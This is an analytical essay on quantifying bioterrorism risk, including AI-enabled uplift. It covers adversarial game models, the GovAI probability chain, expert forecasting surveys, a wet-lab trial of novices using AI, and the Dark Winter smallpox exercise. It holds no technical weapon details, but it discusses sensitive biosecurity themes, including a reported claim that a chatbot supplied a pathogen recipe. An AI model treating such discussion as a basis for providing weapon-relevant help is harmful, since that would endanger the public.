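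Rios and Rios Insua's example concerns undercover marshals on aircraft. The government must decide whether to put them on all flights, and terrorists must decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing what the government decided. The government scores each possible outcome from 0 to 100, and estimates that a hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without them. If there is an attempt, the average score is 72 with marshals and 28 without. If there is no attempt, the score is 80 with marshals and 100 without. Using marshals is therefore the better choice when the chance of an attempt exceeds about 31%.

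To estimate that chance, the government has to consider what the terrorists expect it to do, which depends on what they think it expects of them, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain as far as the government's information allows, then use a deliberately vague estimate and test whether the answer depends on it. In their model, the government assigns an 80% chance to a class of attacker that can analyse its decision and 20% to a class whose reasoning it knows much less about. When attackers can see the defence, as in Brown and colleagues' model, they do not have to guess it, so the chain is much shorter.

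Researchers disagree about how reliably an attacker would choose its own best option. Paté-Cornell and Guikema proposed making the probability of each attack proportional to its value to the attacker, so that second-best options keep a substantial chance. Rios and Rios Insua reject this because an ideal attacker would always choose the best option. They are right about an ideal attacker, but Aum Shinrikyo's leader, who started and stopped projects on apparent whims, was not one. The ministry can try both rules. With proportional choice, d01 leaves an average damage of about 7.4, still worse than the 6 that d02 guarantees, so the disagreement does not affect the decision here.

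The weak point of adversarial risk analysis is the ranges. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* applies the method to terrorists' web browsing using invented data, because no accurate information was available. A ministry studying bioterrorism would be in much the same position, but its guesses would at least be in a form that an intelligence analyst could correct, such as "this group values publicity between two and five times as much as deaths".

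### Adding chance events

Even an attacker with a clear aim cannot be sure that an attack will work. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) keeps the three moves of the defender-attacker-defender model but adds uncertainty about whether the attacker carries out the plan successfully, whether anyone detects the attack, and how severe the consequences are. The paper uses the model to compare the risk under existing defences with the risk after a new investment. It demonstrates the model on a bioterrorism problem with notional data, so the results are weak evidence about actual risks.

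Adding chance events lets the ministry put a value on improving the odds. Suppose it has bought d02 and has a 60% chance of detecting an attack in time to identify it and respond. Timely detection limits the damage to 6. Without it, the three attacks do 6, 8 and 7. The average damage is then 6, 6.8 and 6.4, so the attacker chooses a02. If better surveillance raises the chance of detection to 90%, a02 does 6.2 on average and is still the attacker's best option. The improvement reduces average damage by 0.6 units, which the ministry can compare with the reduction it would get from spending the same money elsewhere.

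Ezell and colleagues' position is closer to the committee's here than it first seems. Like the 2006 tree, this one assigns probabilities to branches, but only for events that nobody chooses. A ministry that already has an event tree could keep most of it and replace the branches where a person decides.

### Hiding part of the defence

An attacker may see the vaccine stockpile without knowing how well officials could use it. Brown and colleagues discuss an extreme case, in which the attacker sees the stockpile but knows nothing about the possible responses. Against d02, such an attacker compares only the initial damage from each attack (6, 8 and 7) and chooses a02. Officials who expect this can put all their effort into the stronger response to a02 and reduce the damage to 6, compared with 6.5 when nothing is secret.

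If the attacker has discovered the secret, however, it will choose a03, for which officials have not prepared, and do 7 units of damage. Relying on secrecy reduces damage by half a unit if the secret holds and increases it by half a unit if it doesn't, so in this example it makes sense only if the secret is more likely than not to hold. Identifying the attack quickly would also limit damage to 6 units, without depending on the attacker's ignorance.

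Brown and colleagues would rather broadcast than hide a response that is about equally effective against every attack, in the hope of deterring an attacker. They conjecture that hiding a response may help if it is far better or worse against one attack than against the others, because secrecy can steer the attacker toward an attack that officials can handle. But they add that the effect of secrecy is extremely hard to predict. The ministry should probably publicise its general ability to treat patients and trace contacts, and be more careful about revealing a gap in its stockpile.

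### Deterring an attack

The attacker in Brown and colleagues' model always attacks. To study deterrence, an analyst has to give the attacker an alternative. If conventional weapons could do 4 units of damage, the attacker would still choose a biological attack under d02, where it does 6.5 units. Under d04, a biological attack would do only 3.5, so the attacker would switch to conventional weapons.

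The ministry could truthfully report that d04 had deterred the biological attack, but the public would still suffer 4 units of damage. The extra spending would have reduced total damage by 2.5, not by 6.5, so a model that leaves out the group's other weapons will overstate the value of deterrence. The group also does slightly more damage than a biological attack would have done against the same defence. The ministry may still prefer this outcome if a biological attack could do much more damage than its average, for example by spreading disease across borders.

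For deterrence to work, the group also has to know about the defence and believe that it works. The idea of deterring attacks through resilience has support in current policy debates, including in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity. In the game, resilience means that the defender's last move is so effective that the attack is no longer worth making.

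No game model from 2025 or 2026 seems to deal specifically with AI-assisted biological attacks. The nearest one with an explicit condition for deterrence concerns flaws in AI systems. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a Stackelberg game, meaning one in which the defender commits first and the attacker responds after seeing that commitment. Both sides then race to find a flaw. If the defender finds it first, the opportunity disappears. If the attacker does, the attacker profits until the defender repairs it. The attacker gives up when:

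*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*

- *m* is the rate at which the defender finds flaws before an attack.
- *μ* is the rate at which the defender repairs them after one.
- *v* is what the attacker gains for each unit of time that the flaw stays usable.
- *r* is how much a unit of effort speeds up the attacker's search.
- *c* is what that unit of effort costs the attacker.

Because the model multiplies the defender's two rates, prevention and recovery can compensate for each other. If an AI tool makes the attacker's search twice as productive, the defender can restore deterrence by finding flaws twice as fast, repairing them twice as fast, or doing both about 41% faster. If the tool also doubles how fast the defender finds flaws, deterrence holds without any other change.

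Defences that fall short of the condition still help. An attacker who chooses the best level of effort succeeds about 29% of the time when defences are at half the required level, and 50% of the time when they are at a quarter. Deterring attacks entirely can cost more than it saves. For a fixed repair speed, Majumdar and Chavan find that it is worthwhile only if one more unit of discovery costs no more than *L* × *c* / (2 × *v* × *r*), where *L* is the defender's loss per unit of time that an attack lasts. If AI doubles *r*, that limit halves and the discovery needed for deterrence doubles. A defender might then reasonably accept some attacks.

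Better defences can also make an attacker try harder for a while to keep up, even as the chance of success falls. If the ministry sees more suspicious orders after tightening its checks, the checks have not necessarily failed.

The condition does not apply directly to biology. The attacker in Majumdar and Chavan's model loses only effort, whereas an extremist who fails may go to prison or become infected. The model also assumes that damage builds up steadily until someone repairs the flaw, but an epidemic does not grow steadily. The ministry can use the model to consider whether a change would encourage or discourage the attacker, but not to estimate how much spending would deter its group.

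### Several attackers

Most of these models have one attacker, and the ministry may face many. Return to the version in which officials can identify each attack, and suppose that one expert group always picks the most damaging option while several unskilled groups can manage only a02. For *n* unskilled groups that each attack once, the total damage is:

- with d01: 9 + 5*n*
- with d02: 6 + 6*n*

The ministry should buy d02 if there are one or two unskilled groups, and d01 if there are four or more. AI could therefore change the best defence by enabling more groups to try, even if it made no single attack more harmful. An analyst who models all the groups as one very capable attacker would miss this effect.

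The distinction also matters for decisions about releasing AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and defenders. Keeping a model private delays only those who can't get a similar one elsewhere. A state agency might steal the model or use a foreign one, while a small defensive team might have to wait. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to obtain an adequate substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years.

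These figures determine how much each group gains from an immediate release. After a year, about 61% of the sophisticated adversaries would have had a substitute anyway, so on average they gain 39% of the model's usefulness from the release. Defenders gain 50%, and opportunists with no other source gain nearly all of it. For a model that could help with biological weapons, opportunists may be the deciding factor, because release would lower the barrier for many of them at once. Commey does not recommend a single policy. Each of the paper's four release policies is best under some combination of assumptions, and how often each is best depends heavily on the ranges the analyst allows.

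One of those policies gives defenders the model before everyone else. Landolt and colleagues favour it for models that can find software flaws. In their game, an AI company decides when each side gets the model, and then attackers and defenders compete. Giving it to both at once does not help the defenders, because they must write a repair, test it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. An early release gives defenders time to do this. The company does best with a limited delay, because waiting also has a downside. However, the figures for how much the AI models help each side are estimates from a panel of language models, not measurements.

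In Commey's model, a head start helps defenders only if their protection is in place before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release. Under the baseline for sophisticated adversaries, with a head start of one year, a defence that takes six months on average to put in place, as new order-checking software might, is ready in time in about 64% of cases. If the average is five years, as it might be for a new vaccine, the figure is about 12%. The ministry would gain little from early access to a model unless it had already chosen defences it could put in place within months.

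## Turning a scenario into a probability

The damage figures in an attacker-defender game are averages, so each depends on an estimated probability. The ministry calculated its probability, one in 2,000 over a decade, by multiplying the probabilities of the four steps in its event tree. Recent models of AI and biological risk work the same way, with more careful inputs but mostly the same weaknesses.

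### From a story to a chain

Each probability in a chain should be conditional, meaning that it applies only to cases in which all the earlier steps have already succeeded. The ministry's chain is:

chance of mass casualties = chance of an attempt × chance of getting material, *given an attempt* × chance of a working weapon, *given the material* × chance of mass casualties, *given a weapon*

Most of these estimates come from experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with cybersecurity, where a panel can start from decades of recorded incidents. It recommends including biological weapons specialists, biodefence practitioners and people who can interpret AI test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which is meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gives a best guess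 and a range for every parameter.

A computer can then combine the ranges by **Monte Carlo simulation**. It draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle result is the median, and the interval containing the central 90% of results shows how uncertain the answer is, if the input ranges were right.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives the wrong answer when an expert pictures an average group at every step. Suppose that one extremist group in five is competent, with an 80% chance of getting its material and a 50% chance of turning it into a weapon. The others have a 5% chance of getting material and no chance of making a weapon. On average, a group has a 20% chance of getting material and a 10% chance of turning it into a weapon, which are the ministry's figures, and their product is 2%. But four-fifths of the groups that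 get material are competent, so the chance of a weapon given the material is 40%, and the correct product is 8%. The ministry's one in 2,000 becomes one in 500, although both of its estimates were correct for an average group.

Dependence can also lower the answer. A group that works slowly to avoid attention may run out of money.

Adding detail also tends to lower the estimated probability. An analyst who gives each of ten steps an 80% chance gets 11% overall. An analyst who splits the same plot into twenty steps and still gives each about 80% gets 1%. This is sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy.

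A chain also describes only one route. If the ministry's tree covers one way of obtaining material and omits three equally promising ones, the total risk is about four times higher than the tree's estimate, and the arithmetic doesn't reveal the omission. Readers rarely notice a missing route, though they usually notice a step that looks too easy.

One factor in the calculation can affect the result as much as all the others combined. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) estimates the chance that each step in an AI model's answer would work, multiplies these chances and simulates the outcome. Calculating the risk for a whole population also requires an estimate of how often people try, which the paper approximates with FBI data on mass murder. The final score is proportional to that estimate, but people who commit mass murder with ordinary weapons may have little in common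 with people who would spend a year on a laboratory project.

### The GovAI model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a six-parameter chain for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. Righetti defines the event narrowly as an individual, or a group of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Aum Shinrikyo would not count, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Righetti chose such small actors because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference.

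The model compares the present with a future in which AI has passed two tests. In a laboratory trial, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who produce a virus of moderate complexity within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. RAND's internet-only teams averaged 3.5. The estimates for this future assume that nobody has added new safeguards in response.

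In this table, an arrow marks a figure that changes in the AI scenario.

| Parameter | People with a doctorate in laboratory biology | People with a science or engineering degree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the necessary money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Technical success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Escape from detection and other practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
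| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Spread into an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations and reports these results, with 90% ranges:

| Result | Present | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus and avoid being stopped | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
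| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Over ten years, a steady 0.15% a year amounts to about 1.5%, and 1.05% a year to about 10%.

The higher figure applies only if AI passes both tests, so it is not a forecast for existing AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI did slightly worse on the core tasks, not ten points better. However, the trial used 2025 models, and its participants and tasks differed from those in the GovAI scenario.

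The two ranges for annual probability overlap, since the upper limit for the present is higher than the central figure for the AI scenario. This overlap comes largely from uncertainties that both estimates share, so it does not imply that AI could make no difference. If attempts are ten times rarer than the model assumes, both probabilities fall tenfold and their ratio stays at seven. The model is therefore a better guide to how much AI would multiply the risk than to how large the risk is.

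### Redoing the arithmetic

Anyone can check a model this simple. For the present, multiplying down the first four rows gives the expected number of attacks a year from each group:

- doctorates: 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 / 1,000,000 = 0.0060
- graduates: 20,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.03 / 1,000,000 = 0.0020
- everyone else: 200,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.33 × 0.01 / 1,000,000 = 0.0007

These add up to 0.0087 attacks a year, or about one every 115 years. One in five attacks becomes an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic is about 0.17%. The same calculation for the AI scenario gives one attack about every 15 years and an annual probability of an epidemic of about 1.4%.

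This calculation treats the third row as the share of people who get through. The report's summary table mislabels that row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The section on this parameter defines it as a success rate, and gives people with doctorates the higher figure because they can offer more plausible reasons for what they are doing. If the label were correct, they would be caught twice as often as graduates.

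The mistake doesn't show in the present-day estimate, because both readings give about 0.17%. In the AI scenario, the literal reading gives 2.4% instead of 1.4%. Someone who copied the table into a spreadsheet could check the first result, find it correct, and then overstate the effect of AI by about one percentage point.

The figure for graduates and everyone else also varies within the report. It is 33% in the summary table, 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in one sentence of the text. Depending on which figure is used, the AI scenario comes to about 1.1%, 1.4% or 2.0%. These differences are small compared with the range of 0.15% to 12.75%, but a commissioner should ask for one set of inputs.

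### Medians, averages and "expected" deaths

Even with the right label, multiplying the table's figures does not reproduce the simulated results. Multiplication gives about 152,000 people who are capable today, while the simulation gives 89,000.

One reason is that a point value need not lie in the middle of its range. Righetti gives graduates' technical success as 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 4%. If an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, the middle of that range is about 0.6%, so most simulated values fall below 1%. Adding the three groups pushes the median up a little, because any one group's value can turn out very large. The simulated figure reflects both effects, which simple multiplication leaves out.

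The difference between a median and an average matters more for the death toll. If a quantity is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, its median is 10 but its average is 37. The central figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians, although the report calls them expected deaths, a term that normally means an average. A quick check, multiplying the annual probability of 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths, gives 3,750 deaths a year instead of 2,000.

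The true average is probably higher still. If the simulated death tolls follow the lognormal shape the model uses for many of its inputs, where doubling and halving are equally likely, the average is about four times the median. That would mean roughly 8,000 deaths a year at present and nearly 60,000 in the AI scenario. The average exceeds the median mostly because of a small chance of a very severe epidemic. The report values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, using $8.75 million per death. The average loss, which an insurer would want to know, would probably be several times larger.

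### Which inputs drive the answer

Only one of the changes in the AI scenario comes straight from the laboratory test that defines it. The rest are judgements about what else would happen. Adding the changes one at a time to the table's figures separates them:

| Changes included | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Graduates' technical success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Technical success also doubles for people with doctorates | 0.69% |
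| It also rises tenfold for everyone else | 0.81% |
| Attempts also double among everyone without a doctorate | 1.38% |

The trial result alone accounts for about a third of the increase. The largest of the other changes is the last, which is based on the assumption that more people will attempt an attack if they know AI makes it easier. This is plausible, though no trial has measured the effect, and it partly addresses the criticism that the terrorists in the 2006 American event tree did not respond to changes in their chances of success.

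The AI scenario doesn't change the third row of the table, even though one of the scenario's two tests is about planning. Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. AI would help people past the practical obstacles, but the people who reach that point would be less able on average, because AI had helped them through the laboratory work. This treats the dependence between stages carefully, but it also means that the planning test adds nothing visible to the estimate.

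The main source of risk also shifts from people with doctorates, who account for about 70% of the present risk in the table, to graduates, who account for 63% in the AI scenario. The share from people with doctorates falls to 18%. A government that accepted the model would eventually have to consider a population of millions instead of the small profession it would watch today.

Righetti rates the evidence for each parameter, and the ratings can be set beside the width of the ranges:

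| Parameter | Upper limit divided by lower limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the necessary money | 4 to 10 | High |
| Technical success | 10 to 40 | Low |
| Escape from detection and other obstacles | 2.5 to 7 | Medium |
| Attempts | About 100 | Low |
| Spread into an epidemic | 4 | Low |
| Deaths | 100 | High |

The range for deaths is wide despite good evidence because natural epidemics vary that much, so more research will not narrow it much. The rate of attempts is uncertain because hardly anyone has tried. Righetti compares it with past interest in biological weapons, plots against American presidents and surveys of extremist beliefs. These comparisons and the experts' own answers range from 0.00002 to 100 attempts a year per million people, a factor of five million. Righetti narrows this range by judgement and sets aside the highest answers as probable misreadings of the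 question. Intelligence agencies may have private information that would help.

The narrow range for spread into an epidemic is somewhat suspect, given its low rating. The 20% draws heavily on private conversations, and the report gives few details because they would be hazardous, so readers have to take the figure largely on trust.

### What eleven reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and entered their own figures. Their median estimate was that the annual probability would rise from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) in the AI scenario. Deaths would rise from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

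These figures are close to Righetti's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, and people tend to stay near a number they have just seen. The reviewers also saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise theirs. Righetti looked for experts with differing views but recruited them by convenience. They were each advised to spend about five hours on their forecasts.

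The medians also hide disagreement. On some parameters, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's, so at least one of them was badly overconfident. Among the experts alone, the median probability tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while the median death toll rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. One person could hardly hold both views consistently, but a panel's medians can come from different people.

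The written comments may be more useful than the numbers. One reviewer could not say how escape from detection should depend on technical success, because the two were "too intertwined". Another warned that a person who is good at the science may be terrible at staying hidden, so competence at one step may not carry over to the next. Three chose not to raise the rate of attempts in the AI scenario. Leaving out that increase lowers the table's result from 1.4% to 0.8%, which closes much of the gap with the reviewers' 0.6%.

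GovAI's web summary of the report gives yet another version of the model, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths a year.

### Asking experts for the answer directly

The alternative to a chain is to ask people for the final probability directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how thirteen possible AI capabilities would change it.

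The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test, and some other capabilities had effects of similar size. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that the median expert's estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. The 1.5% sometimes given as the starting figure belongs to a different scenario. The result is encouraging for the invented ministry, which is considering paying for order checks, but it measures experts' confidence in such checks,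 not how well they work.

The survey's 0.3% and the GovAI model's 0.15% support each other at most weakly. The survey counts accidents and attacks by anyone, while the model counts only deliberate attacks by very small groups, with a death toll that can be ten times lower. The projects also overlap, because Righetti helped write the survey and used its answers to inform several of the model's inputs. However, Righetti reports not knowing the survey's overall median when making the estimate.

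Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already did when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now 1.5%.

That inference is doubtful. A respondent who expected the capability to arrive in the 2030s may have assumed that AI would by then be more powerful in many other ways, so part of the jump to 1.5% could come from those other advances rather than the test score. The o3 model was also among the models available in Hong and colleagues' trial, where AI did not noticeably help novices finish the core laboratory tasks. A ministry can use a conditional forecast to learn that a test result would be worrying, but it should ask for a new forecast once the result arrives.

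### How well forecasters predicted the laboratory trial

Forecasts of an experiment can be scored against its results, which is almost impossible for forecasts of a catastrophe. Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

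| Who answered | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated the novices and greatly overestimated AI. The superforecasters were the most accurate. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard a familiar technique is for a beginner. But this ranking is only suggestive, since it rests on 17 virologists and a single trial, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

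Experts overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in the lab, but in the earlier survey, members of the same profession had underestimated AI, expecting it to need several more years to do well on a written test. A ministry could correct for expert forecasts that always erred in one direction. Because these erred in opposite directions, a correction learned from one kind of question would make forecasts on the other kind worse.

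Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Respondents' views therefore ranged from considering the risk negligible to considering it one of the larger risks a government faces. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately had a modestly lower median of 0.18%.

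Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and for the most accurate group from 0.18% to 0.10%.

There are good reasons why such a surprising result did not change respondents' forecasts more. The trial did not measure how many people want to attack, it tested models that were already being replaced, and the outbreak question includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. Some respondents may also never have based their estimate on novices' skill. The forecasts converged after the results, but respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, and people can agree more closely without becoming more accurate.

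The panel expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They also said that if a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%, a little over twice their earlier estimate.

This gives a rough check on the GovAI model. In the model's table, raising graduates' technical success fivefold, from 1% to 5%, and changing nothing else nearly doubles the annual probability, from 0.17% to 0.33%. The model's result for the direct effect of better laboratory skills therefore roughly matches the panel's. Righetti's headline sevenfold rise comes from a larger improvement in skill and from the further assumptions about who else would benefit and who would try.

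### Useful estimates or false precision?

Putting numbers on a risk can show where people disagree. Two officials can agree that AI poses a "serious" biological risk while one means a chance of one in 50 and the other one in 50,000. If they fill in the same six parameters, they may find that they agree on five and differ only on how many people would try. They can then look for evidence on that question instead of arguing about chatbots. Reviewers of the GovAI model could fill in the parameters themselves in an interactive version, which anyone can use. Numbers also let a government compare a biological attack with natural pandemics or other threats that compete for the same funding.

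Critics can reply that the comparison is only as good as its weakest input. Righetti acknowledges that experts have used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Experience will not settle such disputes soon either, whereas an overconfident weather forecaster finds out within weeks. Ten years without an epidemic of this kind would be 98.5% likely at a yearly risk of 0.15% and about 90% likely at 1%, so they would be almost no evidence for one figure over the other. Favouring the lower figure by twenty to one would take about 350 years without such an epidemic.

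Summaries also often omit what a reader needs to interpret an estimate. They report a rise "from 0.15% to 1.0%" but leave out the range, the condition it depends on and the fact that the event excludes states and organised groups. The decimal places then make the figures look measured, even though the second estimate could be 0.15% or nearly 13%.

Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the decision. If a measure prevented a quarter of the deaths in the AI scenario, its benefit at $8.75 million per death would be about $2.6 billion a year at the lower limit of the range, $31 billion at the median and perhaps $127 billion at the estimated average. A measure costing $500 million a year would be worth buying at all three figures. One costing $50 billion a year would be worth buying only at the average, so that decision depends on whether officials are given the median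 or the average.

A government that thinks AI has only a one-in-three chance of passing the two tests should divide all the benefits by three. The cheap measure's benefits still exceed its cost, even at the lower limit, but the expensive measure's no longer do, even at the average. Despite its enormous range, the estimate is good enough for deciding on the cheap measure but not the expensive one, and quoting it more precisely would not change that.

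The numbers are probably most reliable for ranking inputs. Large changes in the GovAI model's estimates would alter its annual probability, but there would still be a solid reason to study attempts and technical success before refining the count of biology graduates.

### What to ask of an estimate

A commissioner should refuse a probability that arrives without the following:

- **The event.** How many deaths, over what period, caused by whom, and whether accidents count.
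- **The condition.** Which AI capability the estimate assumes, what test would show it, and which safeguards are in place.
- **The statistic.** Whether the figure is a median or an average, with its range.
- **The inputs.** A source for each one, or the word "judgement", with any input that the analyst has withheld marked as such.
- **The links.** How success at one step changes the chance at the next, and which routes the chain leaves out.
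- **The independence of the experts.** Whether they had seen the analyst's figures, or each other's, before answering.
- **The next update.** Which result would raise or lower the estimate, and by roughly how much.

Asking for sources can conflict with security. The organisers of an earlier forecasting tournament with 169 participants asked about catastrophic pathogens but, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, did not collect written reasons, because those might be hazardous. This was a sensible precaution, but nobody can correct a forecast without seeing the reasoning behind it. An outside reviewer with access to the reasons, like the one the ministry needs for its red team, is the best available substitute for publishing them.

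By these standards, the GovAI headline would be longer and harder to misuse: "If a trial showed that AI enabled ten percentage points more science graduates to complete the laboratory work, AI also helped them write satisfactory plans, and nobody added safeguards, the median estimate of the yearly chance that one to five people acting alone start an epidemic killing over 10,000 would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The 1.05% could be as low as 0.15% or as high as 13%, and about two-thirds of the rise depends on judgements that no trial has tested."

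## How results reach preparedness and policy

Officials use exercises and models in five main ways. A scenario can persuade leaders that a threat deserves their time, or show that nobody has the authority to take a necessary step. Models and expert panels can rank what a government might buy. Officials can also agree in advance which events will trigger which actions, and rehearse a response until everyone knows their job. These uses need different evidence. A frightening story may get a minister's attention, but it doesn't help officials choose between checks on DNA orders and laboratory security.

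Some people who brief leaders on biological threats have brought props. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism* reports that in 2001 Randall Larsen, a retired military officer, carried a vial of powder into a White House meeting with Vice President Dick Cheney, and no security officer asked about it. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing on AI. A RAND commentary describes the contents as ingredients that could cause a pandemic "if properly assembled", and Casagrande said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Officials could see how little room the ingredients took up but not whether a novice could assemble them, and the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that most novices would struggle.

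### Dark Winter

Larsen had helped design Dark Winter, the exercise people most often cite as having changed policy. Four American organisations ran it at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. The organisers' account, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, lists former senator Sam Nunn as the president and Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, as himself. Most of the other players were former senior officials acting as the National Security Council, and about 60 people watched.

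The scenario began with 3,000 people infected with smallpox in three states. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine for a country of about 280 million people. By day 13 there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine had run out, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). The scenario's health experts expected to contain the outbreak but warned of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths in the worst case.

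The exercise also exposed a dispute over authority. Some players wanted to quarantine whole areas, but Keating said that governors would not let the federal government turn their states into "leper colonies". That finding holds however fast smallpox spreads, unlike the death toll, which depends heavily on the speed.

The exercise's designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. They based this on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, and wrote that they did not intend it as a definitive prediction. J. Michael Lane, who once ran the smallpox eradication programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), disagreed in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*. He said that in his experience patients rarely infected more than two or three people, and he called the assumption that nobody would effectively isolate the sick "totally unrealistic". Milton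 Leitenberg, a researcher at the University of Maryland, similarly told Clark (2009), in *New Homeland Security Science Chief Nominee Sparks Debate on Bioterror Threat*, that the exercise had tripled the normal transmission rate and so guaranteed a disaster whatever the players did.

The size of an outbreak depends heavily on how many people each case infects. Starting from 3,000 cases, the third round of infection produces 3 million new cases if each person infects ten others (3,000 × 10 × 10 × 10), 81,000 if each infects three, and 24,000 if each infects two.

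*Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) examined 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. In the median outbreak, each initial patient infected two people, with a range of 0 to 38. The median was 1 in outbreaks that stayed in the community and 12 in those that spread mainly in hospitals. It was 5 where doctors missed the first case and 1 where they recognised it.

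These figures partly support both sides. Ten is a defensible assumption for the first round of a surprise attack, when doctors who have never seen smallpox might admit patients to ordinary wards. It is much harder to defend for later rounds, because doctors would then be looking for the disease, and health workers controlled all 30 outbreaks that Bhatnagar and colleagues could study in detail. But the critics' "two or three" may be too low for an attack with thousands of initial cases, where the average matters more than the median. If nine out of ten patients infect one person each and the other infects 31, the median is 1 but the average is 4.

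The choice of assumptions also affects how much vaccine a government buys. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* estimates that an attack infecting 100 people would require about 9.1 million doses under one set of assumptions. If each patient infects two others and the response starts later, the estimate is about 3.3 million. In the first case, the estimate ranges from 14,700 to 29 million doses because it is uncertain how many people officials would vaccinate for each patient.

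*Smallpox Models as Policy Tools* describes an April 2002 meeting where smallpox modellers discovered that they had interpreted the same published description of when patients become infectious differently. This explained some of the most striking differences between their results. Numbers taken from past outbreaks can also depend on local conditions. The organisers of Dark Winter cited Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak, but Barrett objects that the exercise largely ignored why that outbreak was so severe, including the marginalisation of Kosovan Albanians and their poor health services.

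Larsen replied to Leitenberg that Dark Winter was meant to force the authorities to develop a strategy. This is a good defence of using the exercise to get attention, but not of using its worst case to decide how many people to vaccinate.

### What Dark Winter changed

Nunn described the exercise to Congress a month later, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to it several times. The strongest claim that it changed policy comes from a profile of the organisers in Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. It reports that Tara O'Toole, one of the designers, and others briefed Cheney in September 2001, and that the government ordered new vaccine within the week.

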